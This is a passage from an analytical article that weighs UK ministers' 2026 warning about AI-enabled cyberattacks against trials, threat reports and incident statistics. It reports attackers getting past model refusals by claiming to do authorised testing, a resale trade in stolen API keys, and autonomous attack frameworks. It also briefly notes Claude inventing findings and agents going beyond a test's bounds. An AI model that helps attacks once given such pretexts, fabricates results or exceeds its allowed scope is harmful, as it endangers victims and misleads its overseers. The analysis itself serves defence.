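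The NCSC still expected defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because, as the joint post had also argued, they own the systems and can change them. But it wrote that this was "not a given". Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, had been more pessimistic in September. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, he calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will grow while automated defence might struggle to keep up. The obstacle he describes is mainly organisational. An attacker can use an AI agent without caring what it breaks, but a defender has to get permission first and answer for the consequences.

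### What would count for or against the forecasts

PHIA requires a judgement to be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a probability and a timeframe. The ransomware forecast has all three, but two of its terms are vague. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that queries an AI model while it runs, or one that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help. Investigators could find traces of the first kind in the program, but the second is hard to detect and may well have appeared already.

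"By 2028" is also ambiguous, because it could mean by the start or the end of that year. If the NCSC meant an 85% chance by the end of 2028, and the risk is the same every month, the chance of such an attack by the start of 2028 would be about 64%, which is only "likely" on PHIA's scale.

One confirmed case would fulfil the forecast but provide little information. If a sceptic put the probability at 50%, an attack would favour the NCSC's 85% estimate by 1.7 to 1 (85 ÷ 50), while the absence of one would favour the sceptic's by 3.3 to 1 (50 ÷ 15). A 2028 with no reported attack would therefore count against the NCSC's estimate about twice as heavily as an attack would count in its favour, assuming that victims and investigators would report any case. A single attack would also not show how common such attacks were or how much damage AI had added.

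The "unprecedented rise" is harder to test. "Real prospect" is not a term on the scale, and although it resembles "realistic possibility", nothing suggests that Horne meant 40% to 50%. He also didn't say which incidents he was counting. The review records 80 nationally significant ones. The steepest recent rise was in the year to August 2025, when the total went from 89 to 204. At the same rate of growth from 80, the new total would be about 183, still below the 204 recorded two years earlier.

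A better test would be to look at how attackers got in. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services. If Horne is right about the cause, the share that begins with software flaws should grow, attackers should exploit flaws sooner after a patch comes out, and organisations that patch slowly should suffer most. If incidents rise mainly through phishing and stolen passwords, AI may still be responsible, since it writes good phishing messages, but that would fit the NCSC's January 2024 forecast better than the one in Horne's letter.

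## Whether AI ends attackers' dependence on rare skill

If most break-ins begin with phishing, stolen passwords and other familiar methods, a shortage of expert hackers may not be what has held criminals back. Kendall and Jarvis assumed that it was. They never set out their argument step by step, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The most serious attacks have depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals.
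2. AI can now do the work that required their skill.
3. Criminals will get access to AI that can do it.
4. More people will therefore be able to mount serious attacks, and they will attack firms of every size.

The ministers did not state the assumption that attackers would have access to models like Mythos. Their argument fails without it, because Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public at the time.

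The conclusion could come true in two ways. AI could let people with little skill do what only experts could do before, or it could let each expert attack more firms. The letter's wording suggests the first, and a week later Jarvis said that AI was "lowering the barrier to entry for our adversaries". The difference matters to a firm with decent defences, because an expert with more time is a danger to it, while a novice may give up at the first obstacle the AI can't handle.

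### Skill that criminals can rent

Criminals who lack rare skill have long been able to rely on other people's. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) traces this history from the 1980s, when a few enthusiasts broke into networks with tools they had built themselves. Newcomers in the 1990s used tools that other people had written, often without understanding how they worked. The tools were hard to use, so their makers earned money by helping customers, and eventually found it more profitable to rent out the tools and the help together. Since the 2000s the trade has become specialised. Some groups, for example, break into networks and sell the access, while others rent out large numbers of hijacked computers.

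Rare skill still matters in the cybercrime economy, but a few people can supply it to many. Even these suppliers rarely invent much. Hughes and colleagues argue that new kinds of vulnerability hardly ever come from the criminal underground, which mostly adapts the work of academics, security companies and government agencies.

The attack on Marks & Spencer in April 2025 involved a similar division of labour. The company's chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the intruders got in through "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person whose details they had. Norman believed that whoever instigated the attack was working with DragonForce, a separate ransomware operation. An email described in the BBC's *Hackers tried to 'destroy' M&S, chair tells MPs* shows that DragonForce wanted payment. M&S estimated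 its lost profit at £300 million before insurance.

According to Norman, the attackers got in by impersonating someone and did not need an unknown software flaw. Impersonation takes skill, but the skill is closer to a con artist's than a programmer's. The attackers also had many chances, because about 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and deceiving one could be enough.

Kendall and Jarvis wrote later in the letter that "most successful cyber-attacks exploit simple weaknesses". This can be consistent with their opening statement. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed in a year and 20 of them do serious harm. Experts could be behind all 20 while the other 980 succeed because of weak passwords and old software, and both of the ministers' statements would be true. But the M&S attack, one of the most damaging of 2025, began with a deception, so the two groups overlap. The opening statement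 is fair if it means that most serious attacks use something a skilled person made, but too strong if it means that the attackers themselves had rare technical skill.

A criminal who can already rent ransomware probably gains little from a model that can write it. Hughes and colleagues found something like this in a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. People who could already program were using AI to look things up and check their code, while those with little skill had not found it much use compared with ready-made scripts. AI had made the most difference in businesses that were already highly automated, such as social media bots and the manipulation of search results.

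They also found that newcomers value the company of other hackers, which a chatbot can't easily replace, as much as the knowledge. Skill is only one limit on a criminal business. Someone still has to turn stolen data into money and deal with customers, and much of that work is dull.

The study covers the forums, not organised crime groups or states, and anyone who had found a very profitable use for AI would have had good reason not to post about it. Hughes and colleagues published it in March 2026, so their evidence covers early adoption of AI and can't show what criminals would do with the models that appeared that spring.

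### Experiments with novices

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that "uplift" usually means a change in human capability or performance due to AI access. Measuring uplift requires comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it. AISI's tests of Mythos had no human participants, so they could not show how much the model would help a beginner. Experiments that can show this are rare in hacking.

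The most relevant study is a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading models of 2025 such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and RAND published it six weeks after the ministers' letter.

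The results did little to support the ministers' claim. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, so Aguirre and colleagues thought it did more to get people started than to improve their work throughout.

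A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If half the participants were novices, about 39 of them had AI and 39 did not, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly 20 points either way. An improvement of 18 points would matter a great deal in practice but might not be statistically significant. The result for the harder attacks is more informative, because almost no novices completed them in the eight hours allowed, even with advice from a 2025 chatbot.

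That finding was out of date before RAND published it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model act on a computer by itself. They used two publicly available models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole exercise cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions were plain and contained no real security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

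In the trial, a novice had to understand the model's advice and act on it. The agent did that part too, so the novice's lack of skill mattered much less. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do tasks that fairly technical people had been unable to do a few months earlier. This is the best evidence for the ministers' claim that AI can do the skilled part of the work, and it does not depend on Mythos.

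It is still a test of software run by researchers, and no novices took part. Someone with no technical background might install the tool incorrectly or fail to notice that it had gone wrong. One model also saved time by building on another model's progress on the target. As in AISI's tests, nobody was defending the systems.

A narrower experiment, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), studied 24 novices and 24 experts working out what a program does without its source code, a common step in finding vulnerabilities. Each person did two challenges and had AI for one, chosen at random. AI roughly doubled the novices' comprehension, which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained almost nothing, and false suggestions about vulnerabilities sometimes misled them. But the researchers recruited mainly people who had already used AI for this kind of work, including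 students who had taken courses in analysing malicious software, so even the novices knew far more than most of the public.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a complete beginner at hacking, who solved four of five competition challenges with an AI framework. The beginner was one of the researchers and had a background in systems engineering, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

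A larger sample comes from a 72-hour contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the others. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contest. The contest can't settle the question because teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may already have been better or keener.

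### AI-assisted attacks before the letter

By April 2026, AI and security companies had described several real attacks that Kendall and Jarvis could have cited. These accounts show what criminals did with AI outside a laboratory, but each company sees mainly what happened on its own service and has to guess how skilled the attacker was.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, in about a month. The criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded ransoms ranging from $75,000 to over $500,000. The model helped to break into networks, chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransoms and wrote the ransom notes.

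Anthropic treated this as a sign that AI was lowering the barrier to crime. But the criminal had given the model detailed instructions on preferred methods of attack, which a beginner could not have written. Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence team, was more careful in an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He said one sophisticated attacker could now do what would once have taken a team of them.

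The same report has a better example of an unskilled person becoming capable. A seller based in the UK was offering ransomware kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, and apparently could not have written the encryption or the features that hide the program without Claude's help. Anthropic inferred this from the seller's requests to the model, which are imperfect evidence because people also ask for help with things they could do alone. It documented offers for sale, not attacks on victims. If Anthropic was right, though, AI had let someone with little skill become a supplier, the role in the criminal economy where rare skill had mattered most.

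In November 2025 Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a much more ambitious operation, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

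People did the remaining work, which called for judgement. They chose the targets, built the framework that divided the attack into tasks for the model, and approved each move to a more serious stage. They also had to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work. In one example from Anthropic, the model worked for one to four hours and a person then reviewed its findings in two to ten minutes. At that rate, one person could in theory keep between six and 120 such tasks going at once. This is a large gain for a skilled group. The attack shows much less about what an unskilled group could do, although Anthropic suggested that less experienced groups might now be able to carry out attacks on this scale.

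At least for undefended networks, AISI's April results superseded the view, held by many experts early in 2026, that a person had to stay involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks by itself, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

The case closest to the ministers' prediction came from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. Its *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, of low to medium skill, who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall guards the edge of a company's network, so breaking into one often gave the attacker a way in. The attacker had left plans, stolen passwords and AI-written programs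 on a publicly readable server, which gave AWS a detailed view of the operation and supports its low opinion of the attacker's skill.

AI let this attacker work at a scale that would once have taken a larger and more capable team, but it did not make the attacker an expert. The attacker got into the firewalls because they had weak passwords, no second login step and controls exposed to the internet. Against updated or well-protected systems, the AI's plans failed, and the attacker could not adapt them and moved on to other targets. The case is strong evidence for the ministers' statement that "attackers go where defences are weakest".

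Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100 (Guru, Moix and Klein 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Attackers' technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, explaining about 8% of the variation.

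This evidence does not show that skill has stopped mattering. The score measures how concerning a case looks, including how much the model contributed, and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues also accept that better detection may account for some of the rise. Two-thirds of the 832 accounts used AI to develop malicious software, but only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Most attackers were still using AI to prepare, and either carried out the later steps themselves or never reached them.

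### Whether attackers can get the models

Few attackers could get Mythos while Anthropic restricted it, but with public models the main obstacles are refusals and filters. In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to try three or more times to get past it. Refusals slow people down, probably beginners most, since they are less able to carry on without the model.

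Determined attackers have often got past these measures. In both large campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers told Claude they were doing authorised security testing. Schemes that verify defenders' identities are partly a response to this kind of lie.

Attackers can also use somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a trade in stolen access keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to a model. Thieves take keys that companies have left exposed, brokers sell them, and resellers offer cheap access until the keys stop working. The buyer gets computing power at another company's expense, and the activity appears under that company's name, so checks on new customers do little to prevent it.

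Even so, attackers do not seem to have had access to Anthropic's strongest models. The cases in that report run from December 2025 to August 2026, and apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none involved Mythos or the related Fable models. Anthropic can only report misuse it noticed, but an attacker with such a model would presumably have wanted to use it.

These controls matter less once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its developer can't monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. In July 2026 AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, was about as good at single hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the longer simulated attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a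 gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of either open-weight model.

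In April 2026, AISI first saw the abilities that alarmed the ministers, in Mythos and GPT-5.5. Adding the usual lag for open-weight models to that date gives a rough idea of when anyone might be able to download a model with those abilities. But AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large jumps made by those two. Epoch AI had put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting flaws. If open-weight developers keep to that trend, they would take about seven months longer than the usual lag to match Mythos.

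| Assumption | Months after April 2026 | When open-weight models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| The lag AISI measured in July 2026 | 4 to 7 | August to November 2026 |
| The longer lag of 2025 | 6 to 10 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| The July lag, plus Mythos's seven-month lead | 11 to 14 | March to June 2027 |

Kimi K3 offers some evidence about which of these is closest. In July it averaged 17 steps in the simulated company attack, close to the average for Opus 4.6, released in February, and well below the first Mythos's 22. Kimi K3 was therefore about five months behind the closed models, consistent with the July lag, but had not yet matched Mythos's jump.

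The ministers were right that criminals would get such models. On any of these assumptions, a firm that began preparing in April had between four months and just over a year before that happened. For less demanding attacks, criminals did not have to wait, because the models that solved RAND's challenges were already on public sale when the letter came out.

### Fewer skills, or more attacks from each skilled person

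Both versions of the ministers' argument remain plausible, but one has better evidence. By 15 April, the extortion and espionage campaigns, which were real attacks rather than laboratory tests, had provided good evidence that AI let a skilled attacker do more. The evidence that AI could make an unskilled person dangerous was weaker. It came mainly from the firewall campaign and the ransomware seller, and the only sizeable trial with novices, still unpublished, had found no clear effect on whether they could complete an attack.

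RAND's second study, in June, made it reasonable to believe that a person with very little skill can attack a system that has known flaws and is not being monitored. There is still little evidence that such a person could break into a well-defended company, and the firewall attacker's failures are evidence against it. Anthropic overstated the case in a September report when it wrote that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", since some of the attackers in that report were state spies and trained security students.

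The prediction about firms "of every size" could come true even if no beginner ever learns to hack. Suppose that a skilled criminal wants at least £5,000 for the time an attempted break-in takes, and that one attempt in ten leads to a payment. Only victims likely to pay £50,000 are worth attacking. If AI cuts the time to a tenth, a victim who would pay £5,000 becomes worth attacking too, and there are far more firms of that size. Collecting the money still takes work, which limits how small the victims can get, but the extortion campaign showed AI doing some of that work as well. A small firm that has relied on being too minor to interest an expert is therefore losing that protection.

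## Attacks recorded since the letter

By early December 2026, there had been less than eight months to test Kendall and Jarvis's prediction about criminals. For most of that time, records of real attacks showed little change. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI tools, and American officials described many such incidents. Britain's official statistics stop at the end of August, so they don't cover the period of the reported rise.

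### Britain's annual counts

Each year the NCSC counts the incidents organisations report to it between 1 September and 31 August. Its staff identify those that need the agency's help and grade them by severity. The latest figures come from ITPro, the previous year's from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), and the oldest from TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*.

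| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents the NCSC handled | Nationally significant | Share of handled incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The figure of 80 nationally significant incidents conflicts with what Horne said in April. If it is correct, such incidents fell by 61% in the year Anthropic announced Mythos, although the NCSC received 6% more reports. That fall would seem to be good news for British firms and to weaken the ministers' argument.

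At the CYBERUK conference, Horne said the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that the rate had held fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The counting year was then about 33 weeks old. At four a week, the NCSC would already have handled about 130 such incidents, 50 more than it later reported for the whole year, so a quiet summer can't explain the difference.

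Either Horne's April figure was wrong or the NCSC was counting differently by November. The NCSC might have narrowed the definition, downgraded incidents as it learned more about them, or started counting one campaign against several victims as a single incident. Horne might have been repeating the previous year's average of about four a week without a fresh count. ITPro and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* both report the figure of 80 without comparing it with the previous year's 204, and neither mentions a change of definition.

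The term "nationally significant" was loosely defined. Insurance Times (2025) described nationally significant attacks as those that seriously affect a large organisation or government, or that pose a considerable risk to central government or essential services. HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* (2025) gives a seemingly stricter test, a substantial impact on "national security, economy or critical infrastructure". An attack that badly damages one large retailer meets the first description but may not meet the second.

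HSToday quotes Horne as saying in 2025 that over half of the incidents the NCSC handled were nationally significant, but the figure was 204 out of 429, or 48%. His statement would be correct if the 204 excluded the 18 "highly significant" incidents, the next category up, because 222 out of 429 is 52%.

The table also suggests that 2025 was the unusual year. The NCSC handled almost the same number of incidents as in 2024 but graded more than twice as many of them as nationally significant. Attacks may have become that much worse, as the damage to Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover suggests, or the NCSC may have graded them more severely. The increase, which ministers cited when they wrote to large companies in October 2025, needs explaining as much as the fall does.

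In June, according to RUSI, Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the 80. If the annual total is right, the NCSC must have graded many of these incidents below national significance. That is possible, since an attack on a power company's supplier can be minor, but under the 2025 wording an incident that posed a considerable risk to essential services qualified as nationally significant.

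Until the NCSC explains the difference, these numbers are not reliable evidence that serious attacks have risen or fallen since the letter. Even then, they would be a poor test, because only the last four and a half months of the year they cover came after the letter, and that year ended just as the NCSC began to see more attacks using AI.

New Zealand's official figures allow a better comparison, because its agency, also called the National Cyber Security Centre, publishes them every quarter. It recorded 1,131 incidents in the last quarter of 2025 and 1,164 in the first quarter of 2026, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter One Cyber Security Insights* (2026). NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter Two Cyber Security Insights 2026* (2026) gives 1,129 for the next quarter, which began two weeks before the letter. Highly significant incidents fell from three to one. Reported losses fell by 52%, but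 49 incidents made up about nine-tenths of the second quarter's losses, so a few large frauds could reverse the change. The figures show no early surge, though New Zealand is a small country and they stop in June.

### More flaws found, but no surge in their use

When the NCSC published its Annual Review on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in patches. A week earlier, governments and companies were working on urgent updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that 70% of the world's websites depend on the language and that the flaws could in theory have let an intruder take over a web server without a password.

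This is roughly what Anthropic's researchers and Horne had hoped for in April, with defenders searching for flaws first. But the lack of a surge also has less encouraging explanations. Attackers may need time to exploit newly published flaws, and victims may take months to notice a break-in. Many criminals also have little reason to spend money hunting for unknown flaws while stolen passwords still work. According to techUK, even state-linked hackers often got in during the year to August through flaws that victims had not patched in time.

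At the launch, Horne cited a recent attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets to show how easily hostile actors could exploit civilian infrastructure. Boston 25 News does not connect the attack with AI.

### The rise since September

Three weeks later, on 24 November, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a change in the attacks. The paper, by the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, an incident handler and a data scientist, contains the statement about "a marked rise". Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks".

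Attackers have now adopted programs that direct AI models through an attack with little human involvement. Security professionals built these programs for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists Artex, the one the NCSC was hearing about most, and five others. Artex and Cairn appeared this year and anyone can download them free, according to *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* (UA.News).

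The NCSC attributed the spread largely to the availability of these programs, along with cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed ones. It found that attackers using the programs worked faster and searched more thoroughly than those without them, learned from failures immediately and spent little to operate at scale. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that some victims temporarily lost services and others had their systems breached.

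The size of the rise is unclear. Martin gives no figure, and UA.News, summarising a TechCrunch article, wrote of "several" incidents since September. An increase from two incidents a month to ten would be marked, as would one from 200 to 1,000, but the risk to an ordinary firm would be very different.

Officials saw no rise in exploitation on 3 November and then reported a rise in attacks that had started two months before. The statements are compatible because experts were watching for exploitation of software flaws, while the attacks used other weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attackers got in through default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected APIs (the connections through which programs exchange data), rather than through new or known software flaws. Most of these weaknesses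 have no patch to install, because the mistake is in how the organisation set up or looked after its own systems.

So far this counts against Horne's explanation for an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, if by vulnerabilities he meant software flaws. He was right in a broader sense, because a key left exposed years ago is also a weakness its owner tolerated for too long.

### Alerts from other agencies

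As of November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, had responded to "numerous incidents" involving the same programs. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that the victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex. Martin reports that attackers apparently used it to compromise the European Commission in October.

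Swiss and Irish authorities have also issued guidance on the programs. All this makes it very unlikely that the British analysts imagined what they reported. It is weaker evidence of the scale of the problem, because the agencies share information and repeat one another's advice, and "numerous" is no more precise than "marked".

ITPro reports that a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. CrowdStrike's figure is for organisations attacked and does not show how many were breached or otherwise harmed.

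Infosecurity Magazine reported that another company, Infrawatch, found 8,105 internet hosts running offensive frameworks. Some of those hosts surely belong to penetration testers. One attacker may also run many hosts, and one host may attack many victims or none. The number is a useful sign that the software is in wide use, and it could become more useful if Infrawatch repeats the count in the same way.

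At the start of December the NCSC issued another warning, about laboratory results. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, was responding to AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the simulated network Zero Energy. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that they did so in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Haigh wrote that this did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

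The abilities described in that warning are far beyond anything seen in the autumn incidents. AISI watched leading models get through a hardened network on their own, while the attackers the NCSC described used cheaper models and leaked passwords. Criminals may be capable of more than these incidents show, since those who succeed with simple methods have little reason to try harder ones. They may do so once the easy targets have improved their defences.

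### Why it is hard to count AI attacks

Investigators normally work from what the intruder left behind. Records of network traffic show which requests reached a server and when, but seldom whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI model initiated them. One exception is LameHug, malicious software that Ukrainian authorities linked to a Russian group, which queried a language model for commands while it was running. A criminal who uses a chatbot to write a better phishing email leaves no such trace.

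The frameworks are fairly easy to detect at present because they favour speed over stealth and send large bursts of requests. The incidents that officials recognise as AI-assisted are therefore mostly the noisy ones. If developers make the frameworks stealthier, as the NCSC fears, the number of recognised AI attacks could fall while the real number rises. AI attacks could also be overcounted, because a worried victim may blame AI for conventional scanning software, which is also fast and noisy.

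AI companies may also be seeing less of what attackers do. Much of the best evidence from before the letter came from Anthropic's monitoring of its own models, which doesn't cover attackers who use open-weight models and is less reliable for those who buy resold access. More of the evidence must now come from victims, who usually know less about how the attack was done.

Most victims don't tell the NCSC. The agency received 1,831 reports in the year to August, while its Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises. The government's survey, carried out before the letter, found that 43% of businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, according to ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'*. Many of those attacks were phishing messages that did no damage, but 43% of British businesses is still hundreds of thousands of firms, so the reports to the NCSC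 are a tiny and probably untypical sample of attacks.

Because so few victims report attacks, a small change in reporting habits can look like a change in the threat. A firm that has read about AI attacks may report an incident it would have ignored a year ago. Better monitoring has the same effect. Enrolment in Early Warning rose by 52% over the year, according to techUK, so the NCSC would have found more suspected compromises even if attackers had done nothing new.

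Two weeks after the letter, NCC Group (2026) reported that attacks had risen by 22% from February to March, and presented this as evidence of AI's growing impact. The company sells security services and so gains from alarm, which is a reason to examine its explanation closely. March is three days longer than February, so attacks would have risen by 11% even at a constant daily rate. The company also counted 3% fewer ransomware attacks in the whole quarter than in the previous one. AI may have contributed to the March rise, but the figures are also consistent with an ordinary busy month.

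The number of patches is also not a reliable measure of the number of attacks. A patch alerts attackers to the flaw it fixes, so more patches can mean fewer attacks on firms that install them promptly and more on firms that don't. Some attacks are also hard to classify. If AI finds a flaw, the supplier fixes it, and a criminal then exploits it without using AI against a firm that hasn't updated, AI helped to bring about the attack, but an investigator would probably record it as conventional.

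The number of attacks that use AI can rise without the total number of attacks rising. Suppose criminals break into 1,000 organisations in August, using AI frameworks for 50 of them, and use the frameworks for 200 break-ins in November. If they have swapped old tools for new ones, November's total is still 1,000. If they would not have had time for the extra 150 without AI, it is 1,150. The NCSC's description of faster and cheaper attacks makes some increase in the total likely, but only a consistent count of all attacks could show how large it is.

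Even that count would be hard to interpret, because more than AI changed in 2026. The NCSC warned in March that British organisations faced a higher risk of indirect attacks after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and by April it was tracing most nationally significant incidents to foreign states. A government with a new reason to attack Britain would do so even without better AI models.

### How far the warning has come true

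The ministers expected AI to change who got attacked and how often. There is now official evidence that attackers are using it widely, though the ministers had no such evidence to cite when they wrote. The change came within the year they had asked firms to prepare for. The "few months" that one newspaper attributed to Kendall was a reasonable guess for the first wave, but those attacks were not the sophisticated ones the report had predicted.

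The letter's best-supported claim is that attackers go where defences are weakest. Standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw in the autumn. Reports from several sectors also fit the ministers' claim that no industry would be safe. Nobody has published a breakdown of attacks by size of firm, but Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that AI agents are cheap enough for attackers to examine everyone closely, which would put small firms among the victims.

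The ministers' prediction of how this would happen has been less accurate. The autumn attackers mostly used openly available software and cheaper models to carry out familiar attacks quickly, rather than using models like Mythos to exploit software flaws. The release of free attack software is a simpler explanation for the September start than open-weight models catching up with Mythos. The shortest estimate of their lag did suggest they would catch up between August and November, but testing for weak passwords does not require a model of that quality.

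There is still little sign that AI has replaced rare skill. The NCSC wrote that the tools the agents used offered "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. The frameworks save attackers a lot of work, which suggests that AI lets existing attackers do more. They may also be helping beginners, but the agencies have not said how skilled these attackers were.

The letter did not address the risk that an AI agent might attack outside systems when nobody wanted it to. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had caused security incidents, and within days AISI reported that agents had gone beyond its own test, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

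The NCSC's next Annual Review, covering the year to August 2027, should include the whole period since the rise began. It will be a much better test of the ministers' warning if the agency publishes the number of incidents involving AI and explains what it now means by "nationally significant".

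## The defensive steps the letter asked for

The attackers of autumn 2026 mostly got in through leaked passwords and badly configured systems, the kind of weakness Kendall and Jarvis had asked firms to fix in April. The ministers said firms needed the same measures against AI-driven attacks as against any others. They were mostly right about what firms should do, but they did not tell firms to do it faster, which is now the harder part for many of them.

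### The board

Kendall and Jarvis told directors that cyber security was not something "to delegate to your IT team and forget about". IT staff can install an update, but they usually can't close the online shop for an evening to do it, scrap a machine the factory depends on, or drop a supplier with poor security. Those decisions cost money, which someone has to weigh against a risk to the whole business. According to ICAEW's *New government cyber governance code of practice*, the government believes many boards have little meaningful oversight of cyber risk. They often leave it to technical staff and don't consider it alongside the firm's other risks.

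The ministers referred directors to the UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025), which is mainly for medium and large organisations. Directors can follow it without technical skills, because most of its actions begin with "gain assurance", which means getting evidence, often from an audit or a review, that a security measure works. Under the Code, directors should find out which systems the business can't run without, agree how much risk they will accept, and make both an executive and a non-executive director responsible for cyber security. They should also get a formal report at least every quarter, check that staff assess suppliers in proportion to the risk, and take some training themselves.

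Quarterly reports are too slow for dealing with any particular flaw, because a board that meets in March and June can't approve an emergency update in April. But the board can decide in advance who may take a system offline without asking, and how much business the firm is willing to lose for the sake of safety.

Under the Code, a firm should rehearse its incident plan at least once a year, with outsiders where relevant, and then correct the plan. A rehearsal helps a firm respond to an attack rather than prevent one. It lets people find problems beforehand that they would otherwise find during the attack, such as that the only copy of the emergency phone list is on the network the attacker has locked.

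Insurance helps after an attack by paying for part of the loss. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that small organisations with Cyber Essentials can get free cover, but they gave no limit or conditions. ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* reports only that certified organisations "may be eligible". A small firm should find out how much the policy pays before counting on it.

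### Cyber Essentials

The current rules, in the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), cover five technical controls:

- **Firewalls.** The firm blocks unauthenticated connections from the internet by default, replaces default administrator passwords, and keeps the firewall's own settings page off the internet unless it has a documented need and extra protection.
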